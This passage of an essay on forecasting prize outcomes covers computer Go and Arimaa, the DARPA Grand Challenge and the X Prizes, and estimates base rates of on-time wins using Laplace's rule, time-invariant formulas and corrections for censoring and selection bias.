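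Handicap results were a poorer measure than chess ratings. According to computer-go.info, a person who studied a program could improve their results against it by nine stones or more. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, a much weaker player than the youth champions, gave the commercial version of HandTalk 20 stones and still won. If one rank is worth one stone, the 1995 games put HandTalk at about 8 kyu, an ordinary club player, while Gailly's game put it at about 25 kyu, close to a beginner. The commercial version may have been weaker, but probably not by 17 ranks. Early programs also rarely entered human tournaments, so they had no reliable ratings (Grace 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*).

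Chess programs search through possible moves and score the resulting positions with a formula. This worked badly in Go, which has far more legal moves and no simple way to judge who is ahead. The ICGA, an association for computer games, said the field was "waiting for new ideas" when it introduced the first journal issue devoted solely to computer Go. In August 2006, the Taipei Times wrote that no program had yet come close to beating a professional.

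Around that time programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many partly random games and counting how often the move leads to a win. It therefore does not need a formula for scoring positions. In 2012 Zen, a strong Japanese program, beat the professional Takemiya Masaki after receiving a four-stone handicap. A straight line from 13 stones in 1995 to four in 2012 reaches zero in late 2019. That date is a rough estimate and probably too late, because Takemiya was much stronger than the youth champions.

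DeepMind's AlphaGo added neural networks to the search. One network, trained first on human games, suggested promising moves, and another estimated the chance of winning from a position. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional and the European champion, in five straight games without a handicap. DeepMind kept the result secret until January 2016, so for three months outsiders would have been forecasting an event that had already happened. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1.

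Eight days after that match ended, Zen beat another leading professional, but with a three-stone handicap. The handicap it needed had fallen by one stone in four years. At that rate, a forecaster following Zen would have expected an even game with a professional to be more than a decade away. The Lee match came about 30 years after the first Ing contest, and the prize had been open for roughly half that time.

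### The Arimaa Challenge

Omar Syed, a computer engineer, invented Arimaa after Deep Blue's victory. He wanted a game that people could enjoy playing with a chess set but that would be hard for computers. A player makes up to four steps per turn, which gives about 17,000 legal moves on average, compared with about 35 in chess. Captures are also rarer, so a program has to judge manoeuvres that bring no immediate gain.

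Syed (2015) recalls publishing the $10,000 offer in 2003, with a deadline of 2020. The original rules, given in Arimaa's *Omar Syed vs bot_Bomb*, limited the hardware to a standard computer costing about $1,000, because Syed wanted to reward better software and expected hardware to improve anyway. Nobody could alter a program by hand between the computer playoffs and the end of the match. A winner also had to describe the program in a journal paper before receiving the money.

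At first, the Arimaa prize required the best program to play eight games against one chosen person. Under the later rules, it had to beat three people, playing at least three games against each. A program exactly as strong as its opponents had about a one-half chance of winning the eight-game match, but only a 0.5³, or one-in-eight, chance of winning three best-of-three matches. A forecaster who missed this change would have overestimated such a program's chance of winning by a factor of four.

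The table gives the yearly results from Arimaa alongside the ratings of Sharp, the eventual winner. Sharp was not the challenger every year.

| Year | Games won by the program | Sharp's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 0 of 8 | – |
| 2005 | 1 of 8 | – |
| 2006 | 1 of 9 | – |
| 2007 | 1 of 9 | – |
| 2008 | 0 of 9 | 1513 |
| 2009 | 2 of 9 | – |
| 2010 | 3 of 9 | 2035 |
| 2011 | 1 of 9 | 1980 |
| 2012 | 3 of 9 | 2117 |
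| 2013 | 1 of 9 | – |
| 2014 | 2 of 9 | 2172 |
| 2015 | 7 of 9 | 2487 |

The poor results of the first five years partly reflect a lack of effort. Fotland's program Bomb won the computer contest and lost to the humans in each of those years (Fotland, 2015). But Wu's *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program* reports that Fotland stopped working on Bomb after 2005 and that nobody else produced a better program for three more years. The humans were also improving. In an earlier paper, Fotland wrote that he returned from a summer break to find that players had discovered new strategies and that several now had higher ratings than Bomb. He worked on the program until the end of December but could not close the gap.

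The match scores from 2009 to 2014 did not suggest that a program would soon win. Programs won 12 of 54 games (22%), with no upward trend. At that rate, a program would have about a 12.6% chance of winning a best-of-three match and about a 0.2% chance of winning all three matches.

Ratings gave a better but still uncertain forecast. Sharp gained 137 points between 2010 and 2014, about 34 a year. The humans' 7–2 win in 2014 implies that they were about 218 points stronger than the program they faced. If that program was about as good as Sharp, Sharp would have needed more than six years at that rate to match the humans, reaching their level around the 2020 deadline. Even at that level, it would have had only a one-in-eight chance of winning each yearly match.

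Instead, Sharp gained 315 points in one year and won on 18 April 2015. David Wu, who wrote the program, received $12,000. He told Harvard SEAS's *Alumni profile* that one lucky experiment had led to a huge improvement. In his paper, he gives more of the credit to a combination of changes. Sharp still searched like a chess program, but new code picked out the roughly 3% of moves most likely to matter, so the search could spend less time on the rest. This added 80 Elo points in games against older versions. A better rule for placing pieces near the opposing pieces they could dominate added nearly 80 more, and two smaller changes added about 50 together. In total, Sharp gained around 400 points in those tests.

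Results from the last few weeks before the match were more informative than those from the previous six years. Sharp won 18 games in a row against other programs and went 28–2 in screening games against people. A forecaster who checked the screening results could have raised the estimate well above 0.2% before the first official game, although Wu wrote that the victory surprised everyone.

### Steady progress and new methods

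Chess ratings were useful for forecasting because the same basic method kept improving until it reached the champion's level. The Arimaa winner also used that method, but its last gains came in a jump that could not be predicted from a linear trend. In Go, the old method had stalled so far below professional strength that winning the prize required a new one.

New methods also take time to mature. Monte Carlo tree search spread among Go programmers about a decade before AlphaGo beat Lee, so even if someone had introduced it in 1999, it would probably have come too late for the Ing Prize. Suppose a prize is open for 15 years, a suitable idea has a 5% chance of appearing each year, and an idea takes five years to produce a winner. Only ideas from the first ten years can lead to a win in time, so the chance of a win is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. Counting ideas from all 15 years would give 0.54.

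A forecaster should be especially cautious when an organiser chooses a target because computers are bad at it, since progress on earlier, easier targets is then a poor guide to how quickly programs will improve on the new one. Syed set such a target with Arimaa, and ARC Prize did so when it removed puzzles that simple program searches could solve. But a target that current programs can't reach may still be reachable with the same basic method. Researchers tried Monte Carlo tree search in Arimaa without much success, and the winning program used the chess-style search that Syed had designed the game to resist.

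## The DARPA Grand Challenge and two X Prizes for spaceflight

Programmers preparing for the chess, Go and Arimaa prizes could play as many practice games as they liked, but a team with a robot car or a spacecraft gets few full attempts, and a crash can end its chances for that year. In 2004 no vehicle came close to winning the DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles, but five finished the 2005 race. A private spacecraft won the Ansari X Prize in October 2004, less than three months before the insurance policy funding the prize expired. The Google Lunar X Prize, for a private Moon landing, ended unclaimed in 2018 after its organisers had extended the deadline four times.

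### From 7 miles to 132 in nineteen months

DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. It received 106 applications and chose 15 vehicles, partly based on how they performed on a 1.4-mile obstacle course, which eight vehicles completed. According to Popular Science's *DARPA’s Debacle in the Desert* (2004), the race manager, Colonel Jose Negron, predicted that a team would finish within the time limit, though the other organisers were less sure.

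DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) records where each vehicle stopped on 13 March. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm went furthest, covering 7.4 miles before it veered off a mountain switchback and got stuck. Another vehicle flipped over at its first right-angled turn, four got no further than the start area, and two withdrew before the race.

DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race, over 132 miles, on 8 October 2005. Stanford's vehicle, Stanley, won in 6 hours 53 minutes, and four others finished, according to DARPA (2006). One of the five, TerraMax, needed about 13 hours of driving over two days, so only four met the ten-hour limit.

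The main improvement was in software. DARPA concluded that all the vehicles in the 2005 race were mechanically capable of finishing, and that they differed in how well their software could tell passable ground from impassable ground. In 2004 Carnegie Mellon had relied heavily on human preparation. Scientific American described 14 people using satellite images and maps on the morning of the race to go over every metre of the route for its vehicle, Sandstorm. Stanford's team formed only in July 2004, but it had a rough version of the whole system running by December, and its vehicle, Stanley, then drove many hundreds of miles by itself in testing. But a team did not need to start again from nothing to do well, since Watzman reported that Sandstorm returned in 2005 and finished second, about 12 minutes behind Stanley.

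The field had also grown. DARPA received 195 applications, 160 of them from new teams, and published the semi-finalists' technical papers so that teams could learn from one another. The course may have helped too, since the 2005 route began on a dry lake bed and reached its steep mountain pass only at the end, whereas in 2004 the vehicles had to climb a ridge within the first eight miles.

### Why distance was a poor measure

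Sandstorm covered 5% of the course in 2004, which made the prize look many years away. But a race ends at a vehicle's first serious mistake, so the distance it covers depends on how often it makes one. If a vehicle averages m miles between failures, and is equally likely to fail on any mile, its chance of completing D miles is

exp(−D/m)

This is the earlier formula for a prize staying unclaimed, with miles in place of years.

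The 13 vehicles that tried to start in 2004 covered 29 miles in total, or 2.2 miles per failure. In 2005, 23 vehicles covered 1,112 miles with 18 failures, or 62 miles per failure, about 27 times the 2004 figure. The table shows what different failure rates mean for a field of 23 equally reliable vehicles that fail independently.

| Miles per failure | Chance that one vehicle completes 132 miles | Chance that at least one of 23 does |
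|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | practically zero | practically zero |
| 20 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 40 | 4% | 58% |
| 62 | 12% | 95% |

A field averaging 20 miles would still have looked hopeless, but just one more threefold improvement would have made a win very likely. The model predicts fewer than three finishers, but five vehicles finished, probably because the real vehicles were not equally reliable. They also faced the same obstacles, so their failures were not fully independent.

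The distance a vehicle covers also depends on where the difficult ground is. The four best vehicles in 2004 all stopped between 5.2 and 7.4 miles, where the route climbed into the mountains, so nobody could tell how they would have performed over the remaining 135 miles. By contrast, a program that fails one puzzle on an ARC test can still attempt the others.

The 2004 distances did not show which teams were closest to success. Eleven teams raced in both 2004 and 2005, and the rank correlation between their best distances in the two races is about zero. TerraMax had stopped after 1.2 miles in 2004. Team ENSCO, whose vehicle flipped after 0.2 miles that year, covered 81 miles in 2005. SciAutonics came second in 2004 with 6.7 miles but covered only 16 in 2005.

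DARPA found that its qualifying runs, held in the ten days before the 2005 race, were a much better guide to how the teams would rank. Of 43 vehicles, 23 finished at least one run of a course of about 2.5 miles, and five completed all three runs. But short tests are weak evidence of whether any vehicle will finish a long race. A vehicle that averages 50 miles between failures has an 86% chance of completing three qualifying runs, or 7.5 miles, but only a 7% chance of completing the 132-mile race. Stanford's practice mileage was better evidence of whether a vehicle could finish, provided a forecaster could find out how often people had to intervene when Stanley was driving.

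### The price of insuring the Ansari X Prize

The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis announced the X Prize in May 1996, before he had any prize money or teams, as he recalled in *Using Incentive Prizes to Drive Creativity, Innovation and Breakthroughs* (Diamandis, 2009). It offered $10 million for a privately built craft that could carry three people to 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. He spent about six years looking for the money, and finally secured it through the insurance policy mentioned earlier. This type of policy is called "hole-in-one" insurance because golf tournaments buy it to cover large prizes for a single lucky shot. The policy expired at the end of 2004. SpaceShipOne made the two winning flights on 29 September and 4 October, 88 days before that deadline.

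If an insurer expects to break even, the premium divided by the payout gives the probability of a win. *Peter Diamandis's excellent adventure*, strategy+business' review of Julian Guthrie's book about the prize, gives the premium as $50,000 a month plus a single payment of $1.3 million, but not the number of months the foundation paid. Institutional Investor's *High Tech Financiers in Race for Space* reports that a donation the entrepreneur Anousheh Ansari made in late 2001 paid for the policy, so two to three years is a reasonable guess. The total would then be $2.5 million to $3.1 million, which implies a probability of 25% to 31%.

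The accounts also differ on how much the policy covered. According to strategy+business, it covered half the purse, and a deal with a bank provided the rest. New York Journal of Books' *How to Make a Spaceship* says the policy replaced the bank's money and covered the full purse, and a table in the National Research Council's *Innovation Inducement Prizes at the National Science Foundation* (2007) lists insurance as the only source of funding. If the policy covered only half the purse, the implied probability of a win would double to between 50% and 62%, which is hard to reconcile with an insurer betting that nobody would win.

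Insurers also charge more than they expect to pay out, to cover their costs, profit and risk. If they charge k times the expected payout, the implied probability is

premium / (k × payout)

Hole-in-one insurance gives a rough estimate of k. In Fox Business' *Insurance for Million-Dollar Hole-in-One Contests?*, the head of an insurance company put the odds of a hole-in-one at about 13,600 to one and the lowest price at about $85 a shot. At those odds, the expected payout on a $1 million prize is about $74, so k is about 1.16. Insurance Journal's *Limited risk, low-cost for insurance lets the fun and games begin* (2007) gives a price of $190 to $200 per golfer for a million-dollar shot from 165 yards. At the same odds, k would be about 2.6, though the odds vary with the golfer and the distance.

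| Price as a multiple of expected payout (k) | Implied chance if the premium was $2.5 million | If it was $3.1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no profit or costs) | 25% | 31% |
| 1.16 | 22% | 27% |
| 2.6 | 10% | 12% |

The margin on the X Prize policy was probably at the high end or above it. Nobody had records of private spaceflights comparable to the thousands of earlier shots that golf insurers can learn from. The insurer also had reason to charge more because the buyer knew the teams better. It may therefore have put the chance of a win below 10%.

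That would fit a story the X Prize Foundation's president told in 2007, according to Marginal Revolution's *Funding the X-Prize* (2007). He said the insurer had asked experts at Boeing and McDonnell-Douglas, who considered a win basically impossible within any reasonable time, and had then charged a very low premium. But a quarter of the purse is not obviously a low premium, so either the story was exaggerated or the insurer added a large margin to its experts' estimate.

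The premium was also out of date well before the policy expired. New York Journal of Books recounts that the insurers later realised they were betting against Burt Rutan, SpaceShipOne's designer, and tried to renegotiate. On 21 June 2004 SpaceShipOne flew above 100 kilometres for the first time. At a U.S. House of Representatives (2004) hearing that July, a NASA official presenting the agency's prize programme, Centennial Challenges, said he hoped to see an X Prize winner later that year. A forecaster in July should have given a win a far higher probability than the premium implied, because a team had reached the required altitude and had more than five months to do it twice more.

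### Four extensions for the Google Lunar X Prize

In September 2007 the X Prize Foundation and Google announced a $20 million grand prize for the first privately funded team to land a craft on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back video and images. The dates below come mainly from International Business Times' *Google Lunar Xprize $20 Million Moonshot Award Almost Certainly Has No Winner* and Physics Today's *Google Lunar X Prize hopefuls struggle to lift off*.

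| Date of decision | Deadline | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | end of 2014 | grand prize to fall to $15 million after 2012 |
| 2010 | December 2015 | – |
| 2014 | 31 December 2016 | – |
| 2015 | 31 December 2017 | at least one team to have a launch contract by the end of 2015 |
| August 2017 | 31 March 2018 | – |

The final extension may have been smaller than it looks. Foust writes in *Eyes no longer on the prize* that teams already had until March 2018 to complete their missions, and that the organisers only dropped a requirement to launch by the end of 2017. A forecasting question therefore has to specify whether its deadline applies to the launch or the completed mission. On 23 January 2018, the organisers announced that none of the five finalists would attempt a launch in time.

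Questions asking whether a team would win by the original deadline (the end of 2014), by 31 March 2018, or by whatever deadline was in force would all have resolved no. The last would have stayed open more than three years longer than the first, so forecasters should have given it a higher probability at the start. With an invented hazard rate of 0.05 per year, the chance of a win is 31% by the end of 2014 and 41% by March 2018. The choice of date can also change how a question resolves. Charles Lindbergh won the Orteig Prize in 1927 after its deadline was extended, so a question about the original deadline would have resolved no and one about the extended deadline would have resolved yes.

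If a question's deadline moves with the organiser's, the forecaster also has to estimate the chance of an extension. As an invented example, if there is a 20% chance of a win by the original date, a 50% chance of an extension if nobody wins, and a 20% chance of a win during the extension, the total chance of a win is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.28. The chance of an extension depends largely on who pays for it. Google could keep its own offer open, but the Ansari insurer had no reason to provide further cover for free.

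News of an extension should usually lower the estimated probability of a win by the original deadline, because organisers tend to extend deadlines when they can see that the teams are not ready. The 2010 decision came about four years before the original deadline, so a forecaster had plenty of time to act on it.

XPRIZE notes that Intuitive Machines, a company with roots in the contest, made the first private Moon landing in early 2024. That was about six years after the final deadline, and a landing alone would not have won the prize.

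### Cost, attempts and feedback

| Contest | Cost | Full attempts | Time before a team could try again |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | about $50 of computing per run for the 2025 winner | 189 scored runs by one pair in 2026 | about a day |
| DARPA Grand Challenge | $7.8 million for DARPA to stage the 2005 race | one per vehicle in each race | 19 months |
| Ansari X Prize | about $25 million for SpaceShipOne | three spaceflights by the winner | five days between the winning flights |
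| Google Lunar X Prize | more than $420 million across all teams | none | – |

The DARPA teams could learn a lot between official attempts. Stanford could test Stanley in the desert, see what went wrong and change the software without waiting for the next race, so its feedback was closer to a software team's than the 19-month gap between races suggests. A lunar team could test parts on Earth, but it could not attempt a Moon landing without paying for a launch.

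For a prize like this, a forecaster should separate the chance that a team makes an attempt from the chance that the attempt succeeds. Suppose each of five teams has a 30% chance of success if it launches, and the teams succeed or fail independently. If all five are certain to launch, the chance of at least one win is 83%. If each has only a 10% chance of launching in time, it falls to 14%. In a software contest, almost every serious team submits something, so the chance of an attempt is close to 100%.

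Spending is weak evidence that a team will make an attempt. The 26 Ansari teams spent more than $100 million, about ten times the purse, according to *X PRIZE Foundation* (Hoyt and Phills, 2007). The lunar teams invested about 21 times their grand prize without a single launch. Launch contracts, which the organisers required for the 2017 deadline, were not much better evidence, because a team could sign one and still lack the money or a finished spacecraft.

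## What share of such prizes is won before the deadline

Of 21 threshold prizes whose original deadlines are known and have passed, entrants won seven by the original deadline, which gives a rough base rate of 33%. Entrants won another six later, after the organisers extended the offer or ran the contest again. The 21 include the Ansari X Prize, which a team won before the prize's insurance expired, and the Google Lunar X Prize, which no team won by its first deadline or any later one.

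### Why organisers' lists show more wins

At the National Academies' workshop, the chair, Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School, said most literature on prize design is theoretical, and a panel noted the need for more data. Forecasters can make their own count from the lists organisers publish, but counting only the winners isn't enough.

NASA's *Challenge Winners* covers the Centennial Challenges, a series of technology contests that began in 2005. It lists 19 contests with winners and five that never had one, which would be a success rate of 79%. XPRIZE lists 30 contests, seven of which were undecided at the time. It names a grand prize winner for 20 of the other 23, or 87%.

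These shares are high partly because many of the contests rewarded the best entry. NASA named 28 winners in the first phase of its Deep Space Food Challenge, and XPRIZE's adult literacy prize was for the apps that improved reading skills the most. A contest can also be counted as a success when its hardest part went unclaimed. NASA's Cube Quest Challenge was for small satellites that could operate in deep space, but the list includes only winners of its ground tournaments.

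Other published figures have similar problems. NASA's administrator reported that the agency had held 20 Centennial Challenges events and paid 13 teams, but 13 out of 20 is not a completion rate, because several teams can win at one event. The National Research Council's comparison labels the Ansari X Prize "best in class", although a team had to reach 100 kilometres twice to win it. A forecaster therefore has to check each contest's conditions.

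### Thirty-one threshold prizes

The table includes prizes that required an entrant to meet a minimum standard before the organiser would pay anyone. It leaves out progress prizes and uses the harder level where a contest had two levels of difficulty. For a contest held in rounds, the original deadline is the end of the first round. A prize counts as won in time if the winning result came by the deadline, even if the organiser confirmed it later.

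The table also leaves out the Orteig and CATS prizes. People often cite them as examples of extended deadlines, so including them would mean picking cases by their outcome. It omits the ARC-AGI-3 prize because a forecaster might use the table to predict that prize's outcome.

| Prize | Type | Offered | Original deadline | Won by then? | Eventual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fredkin Prize | software | 1980 | none reported | – | won 1997 |
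| Ing Prize | software | about 1986 | end of 2000 | no | expired |
| Arimaa Challenge | software | 2003 | start of 2020 | yes | won 2015 |
| Netflix Prize | software | 2006 | October 2011 | yes | won 2009 |
| Heritage Health Prize | software | 2011 | April 2013 | no | no known winner |
| Vesuvius, four passages | software | 2023 | end of 2023 | yes | won 2023 |
| AIMO grand prize | software | 2023 | none reported | – | apparently still open |
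| Vesuvius, four scrolls | software | 2024 | end of 2024 | no | no winner |
| ARC Prize, 85% | software | 2024 | 2024 round | no | won 2026 |
| AIMO, 47 out of 50 | software | 2024 | 2024 round | no | unclaimed after three rounds |
| Konwinski Prize | software | 2024 | March 2025 | no | unclaimed after one round |
| Vesuvius, one scroll | software | 2025 | unclear | – | no winner listed |
| Vesuvius, one of 13 scrolls | software | 2026 | June 2027 | – | still open |
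| Ansari X Prize | physical | 1996 | end of 2004 | yes | won 2004 |
| DARPA Grand Challenge | physical | by 2004 | March 2004 | no | won 2005 |
| Power Beaming | physical | 2005 | 2005 round | no | won 2009 |
| Strong Tether | physical | 2005 | 2005 round | no | ended 2011, no winner |
| MoonROx | physical | 2005 | June 2008 | no | expired 2009 |
| Lunar Lander, level 2 | physical | 2006 | October 2006 | no | won 2009 |
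| Archon Genomics | physical | 2006 | unclear | – | cancelled 2013 |
| Astronaut Glove | physical | by 2007 | May 2007 | yes | won 2007 |
| Regolith Excavation | physical | 2007 | 2007 round | no | won 2009 |
| Google Lunar X Prize | physical | 2007 | end of 2014 | no | expired 2018 |
| Progressive Automotive | physical | 2007 | unclear | – | won 2010 |
| Oil Cleanup | physical | 2010 | unclear | – | winner named |
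| Green Flight | physical | by 2011 | October 2011 | yes | won 2011 |
| Qualcomm Tricorder | physical | 2011 | unclear | – | winner named |
| Sample Return Robot, level 2 | physical | by 2012 | June 2012 | no | won 2015 |
| Mars Ascent Vehicle | physical | by 2015 | April 2015 | yes | won 2015 |
| Vascular Tissue | physical | 2016 | unclear | – | won 2021 |
| Rapid Reskilling | other | about 2020 | unclear | – | no winner |

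Some of the less familiar prizes had specific targets. Green Flight required an aircraft to cover 200 miles in under two hours on less than a gallon of fuel per passenger. Vascular Tissue was for lab-grown organ tissue that survived at least 30 days. In Rapid Reskilling, a team had to train 5,000 workers and place them in jobs within ten months.

The shares below are based on the 21 prizes with a known deadline that has passed. The last column counts the rounds of the 13 contests held in rounds, up to and including the first win.

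| Group | Won by original deadline | Won eventually | Rounds won |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and software | 3 of 9 (33%) | 4 of 9 (44%) | 2 of 34 (6%) |
| Physical feats | 4 of 12 (33%) | 9 of 12 (75%) | 7 of 24 (29%) |
| All | 7 of 21 (33%) | 13 of 21 (62%) | 9 of 58 (16%) |

Entrants won the same share of prizes in both groups by the original deadline, but they eventually won far more of the physical prizes, largely because NASA kept running its contests until somebody won. The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize and the Konwinski Prize are newer, and entrants may still win them.

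Entrants won three of the nine software prizes (33%) before the deadline, but the share was higher for prizes with longer windows. Three prizes allowed more than two years, and entrants won two of them, the Netflix Prize and the Arimaa Challenge. Of the six that allowed two years or less, entrants won only the 2023 Vesuvius prize (17%). Most benchmark prizes have short windows, so 17% is the better starting point for them, although it rests on just six cases.

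Some of the classifications are debatable. The DARPA race could count as a software contest, since better software decided it. The ARC Prize could count as two prizes, because the organisers changed the puzzles in 2025. Regolith Excavation could be dropped, since it is in the table only because NASA paid nobody in the first two rounds, which implies a minimum standard. Any one of these changes would leave each group's share between 30% and 36%.

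The five physical prizes with unclear deadlines add uncertainty. Archon Genomics was never won, so it counts as a miss whatever its deadline was, but the other four were won, either before or after their deadlines. Counting Archon Genomics and leaving out the other four would therefore bias the share downwards. If all four were won late, the share for physical feats would be 4 of 17 (24%), and if all were won in time, it would be 8 of 17 (47%).

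### Estimating from a few cases

A forecaster looking only at the ARC Prize at the end of 2025 had two rounds and no wins. The raw share was zero, but nobody should have concluded that a win in 2026 was impossible. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by adding one imaginary win and one imaginary failure. After k wins in n rounds, it puts the chance of a win in the next round at

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

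The rule assumes that every value of the unknown chance p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible before the first round. After k wins and n − k failures, the weight on each value is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and the weighted average of p is the fraction above.

The Jeffreys version adds half a win and half a failure, which gives (k + 0.5) / (n + 1). It starts with more weight on values of p near 0 and 1. One reason to prefer it, given by a commenter on *Rethinking Laplace's rule of succession*, is that it is meant to give the same answer whether the forecaster works in probabilities or odds. That choice can otherwise matter, because treating all probabilities as equally plausible is different from treating all odds as equally plausible.

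After two unclaimed rounds of the ARC Prize, Laplace's rule gives a 1/4 (25%) chance of a win in the next round, and the Jeffreys version gives 0.5/3 (17%). After the 2026 win, they give 2/5 (40%) and 1.5/4 (37.5%). These later figures are estimates for a new contest of similar difficulty, since entrants have now won the 85% prize.

The two methods give different estimates after two rounds because two rounds provide so little evidence. Under Laplace's assumptions, a 90% interval for the chance of a win after two failures runs from about 2% to 63%. With the full table, the methods nearly agree. Seven wins in 21 give 35% by Laplace's rule and 34% by the Jeffreys version, with a 90% interval of very roughly 20% to 50%. For the six software prizes with short windows, the estimates are 25% and 21%.

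*Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* objects that the rule usually overestimates the chance of something that has never happened, because it starts at 50%. A forecaster can replace that starting point with the share from similar prizes. Entrants won three of the other eight software prizes by their original deadlines, or 37.5%. If the forecaster gives this share the weight of two rounds, as Laplace's rule does with its 50%, the estimate for ARC after two failures is

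(0 + 2 × 0.375) / (2 + 2) ≈ 19%

### When there are no natural rounds

Some prizes are open continuously, so a forecaster using Laplace's rule has to decide what counts as a trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, show that this choice changes the answer. In their example, a region has had no earthquakes for ten years. If a trial is a decade, the rule gives a 2/3 chance of no earthquake in the next decade. If a trial is a year, the same evidence gives an 11/21 chance, or about 52%, of no earthquake in that decade.

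As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 1/2. Sevilla and Erdil therefore recommend a formula that depends only on lengths of time. If a forecaster has observed S successes over a period T, the chance of at least one more in a further period t is

1 − (1 + t/T)^−(S + 1)

With no successes so far, this simplifies to t / (T + t). The AIMO grand prize had apparently been open for about 37 months without a winner by December 2026, so its chance of being won in the next 12 months would be 12/49, or 24%.

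The formula also works for the ARC Prize if each round counts as one unit of time. Counting rounds equally is accurate for the last two, because the 2025 and 2026 contests both accepted entries for 222 days, according to dates from Chollet and colleagues and ARC Prize.

| Evidence | Laplace | Jeffreys | Time-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds, no win | 25% | 17% | 33% |
| Three rounds, one win | 40% | 37.5% | 44% |

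The exponent changes from S + 1 to S if the forecaster deliberately started the record at the first success. Such a record was certain to contain a win, so that win is not evidence of how common wins are. This correction applies to someone who started following a sponsor's prizes after hearing about a famous win.

Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula performs badly when success is likely to take a long time and the record is short. If nobody won a newly announced prize for a very distant goal in its first month, the formula would give it a 50% chance of being won in the second.

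### Unclaimed prizes in later rounds

Open prizes are censored cases because their outcomes are unknown. Counting them as failures makes the share of wins too low, and dropping them usually makes it too high, because the prizes still open tend to be the hard ones. A better method is to count each prize for as long as it has run, then remove it.

The next table does this for the 13 contests held in rounds. It counts the Konwinski Prize for only one round and AIMO's 47-point prize for only three, because their later rounds have not happened yet.

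| Round | Contests still unclaimed | Won in that round | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13 | 2 | 15% |
| Second | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Third | 9 | 2 | 22% |
| Fourth | 6 | 3 | 50% |

The chance that a prize stays unclaimed through four rounds is the product of the chances of surviving each one:

11/13 × 9/10 × 7/9 × 3/6 ≈ 0.30

About 70% of such contests should therefore have a winner within four rounds. Counting the two censored contests as failures would give 8 of 13 (62%), and dropping them would give 8 of 11 (73%).

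In this small sample, the chance of a win rose in the later rounds. Laplace's rule predicts the opposite, because each failure lowers its estimate. After three unclaimed rounds, it gives a 20% chance of a win in the next round, compared with the 50% observed. This supports another objection in *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, which is that the rule treats trials as independent even though technology keeps improving. But all three fourth-round wins came in NASA contests for physical feats, so the pattern may not apply to software. The Arimaa Challenge, a software contest, was first won in its twelfth round.

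How to count a cancelled prize depends on why it was cancelled. The Archon Genomics prize was for sequencing 100 human genomes quickly, cheaply and very accurately. XPRIZE cancelled it in 2013 because the industry was advancing faster than the contest, so nobody could win the money any more. By contrast, NASA cancelled UAV Ops, a contest for unmanned aircraft, because of costs and operational problems, and said that the teams' progress was not a factor.

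A forecaster estimating whether an organiser will pay should count both cancelled prizes, UAV Ops and Archon, as failures. To estimate when teams could have met the target, the forecaster can treat UAV Ops as censored from its cancellation date. Treating Archon the same way would be misleading, because the decision to cancel it was related to technical progress.

NASA's list also includes Nanolaunch and Night Rover, two other contests without winners that are missing from the main table. Night Rover closed after nobody registered. Adding these two and UAV Ops as failures lowers the share of physical-feat prizes won from 4 of 12 to 4 of 15, or 27%.

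### How the choice of cases affects the share

Extended deadlines can hide failures to win a prize on time. The overall share won is 33% by the original deadline, but 62% if all eventual wins are counted. Published dates don't always reveal an extension. NASA's list dates MoonROx, a contest for extracting oxygen from artificial lunar soil, to 2008–2009. But NASA first offered $250,000 in 2005, and that offer expired in June 2008. By January 2009 NASA was offering $1 million with a new deadline that June. Someone using only the list would count one missed deadline instead of two. Using the deadline in the first announcement avoids this error.

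People also tend to remember prizes that somebody won. Lindbergh made the Orteig Prize famous, but few people have heard of William Randolph Hearst's 1910 offer for a flight across the United States in under 30 days, which expired unclaimed the following year. Entrepreneur Robert Bigelow's 2004 prize for a reusable capsule that could carry five astronauts also expired without a winner, in 2010.

This memory bias makes the observed share too high. If a prize that somebody won is r times as likely to enter the count as one that nobody won, then

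true odds = observed odds / r

A share of 33% means odds of 1 to 2. If r is 2, the true odds are 1 to 4, and the true share is 20%.

The table gives a rough test of whether this correction is needed. NASA and XPRIZE list both their failures and their successes, so fame should not affect which of their contests appear. Entrants won four of the 11 prizes from those lists with known deadlines in time (36%), and three of the other ten (30%). If fame had inflated the count, the second share should be higher, but it is lower. However, the standard error of the difference is about 20 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a moderate bias.

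Organisers choose how hard their prizes are, which can raise or lower the share that are won. Diamandis said XPRIZE would not be taking enough risk if it launched only prizes it knew would succeed, whereas the European Commission looked for achievable goals. Earlier prizes are therefore more informative for a forecast when their organisers had similar aims to those of the prize in question.

Organisers also change the target after seeing the results. The Vesuvius team set a much harder goal after the 2023 win and an easier one when nobody met that goal. Whether a sponsor's last prize was won is therefore weaker evidence about its next prize than it appears.

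Prize money can also change between rounds. NASA raised the purse for both Power Beaming and Strong Tether from $50,000 in 2005 to $200,000 in 2006. A team won Power Beaming in 2009 with a machine that climbed a cable using power sent from the ground, but nobody ever won Strong Tether, which required an exceptionally strong cable. A larger purse is weak evidence that a prize will be won soon if no material is strong enough to win it.

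The rounds of a single contest are not independent, because they share a target, an organiser and many of the same teams. Two games, Go and Arimaa, account for 27 of the 34 software rounds, so they pull the share down to 6%. Without them, it is 1 of 7 (14%). If the outcomes of n rounds have a correlation of ρ with one another, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent rounds. With a correlation of 0.5, the first two ARC rounds count as about 1.3. Using that number in Laplace's rule gives 1 / (1.3 + 2), or 30% instead of 25%, because two related failures are weaker evidence than two separate ones.

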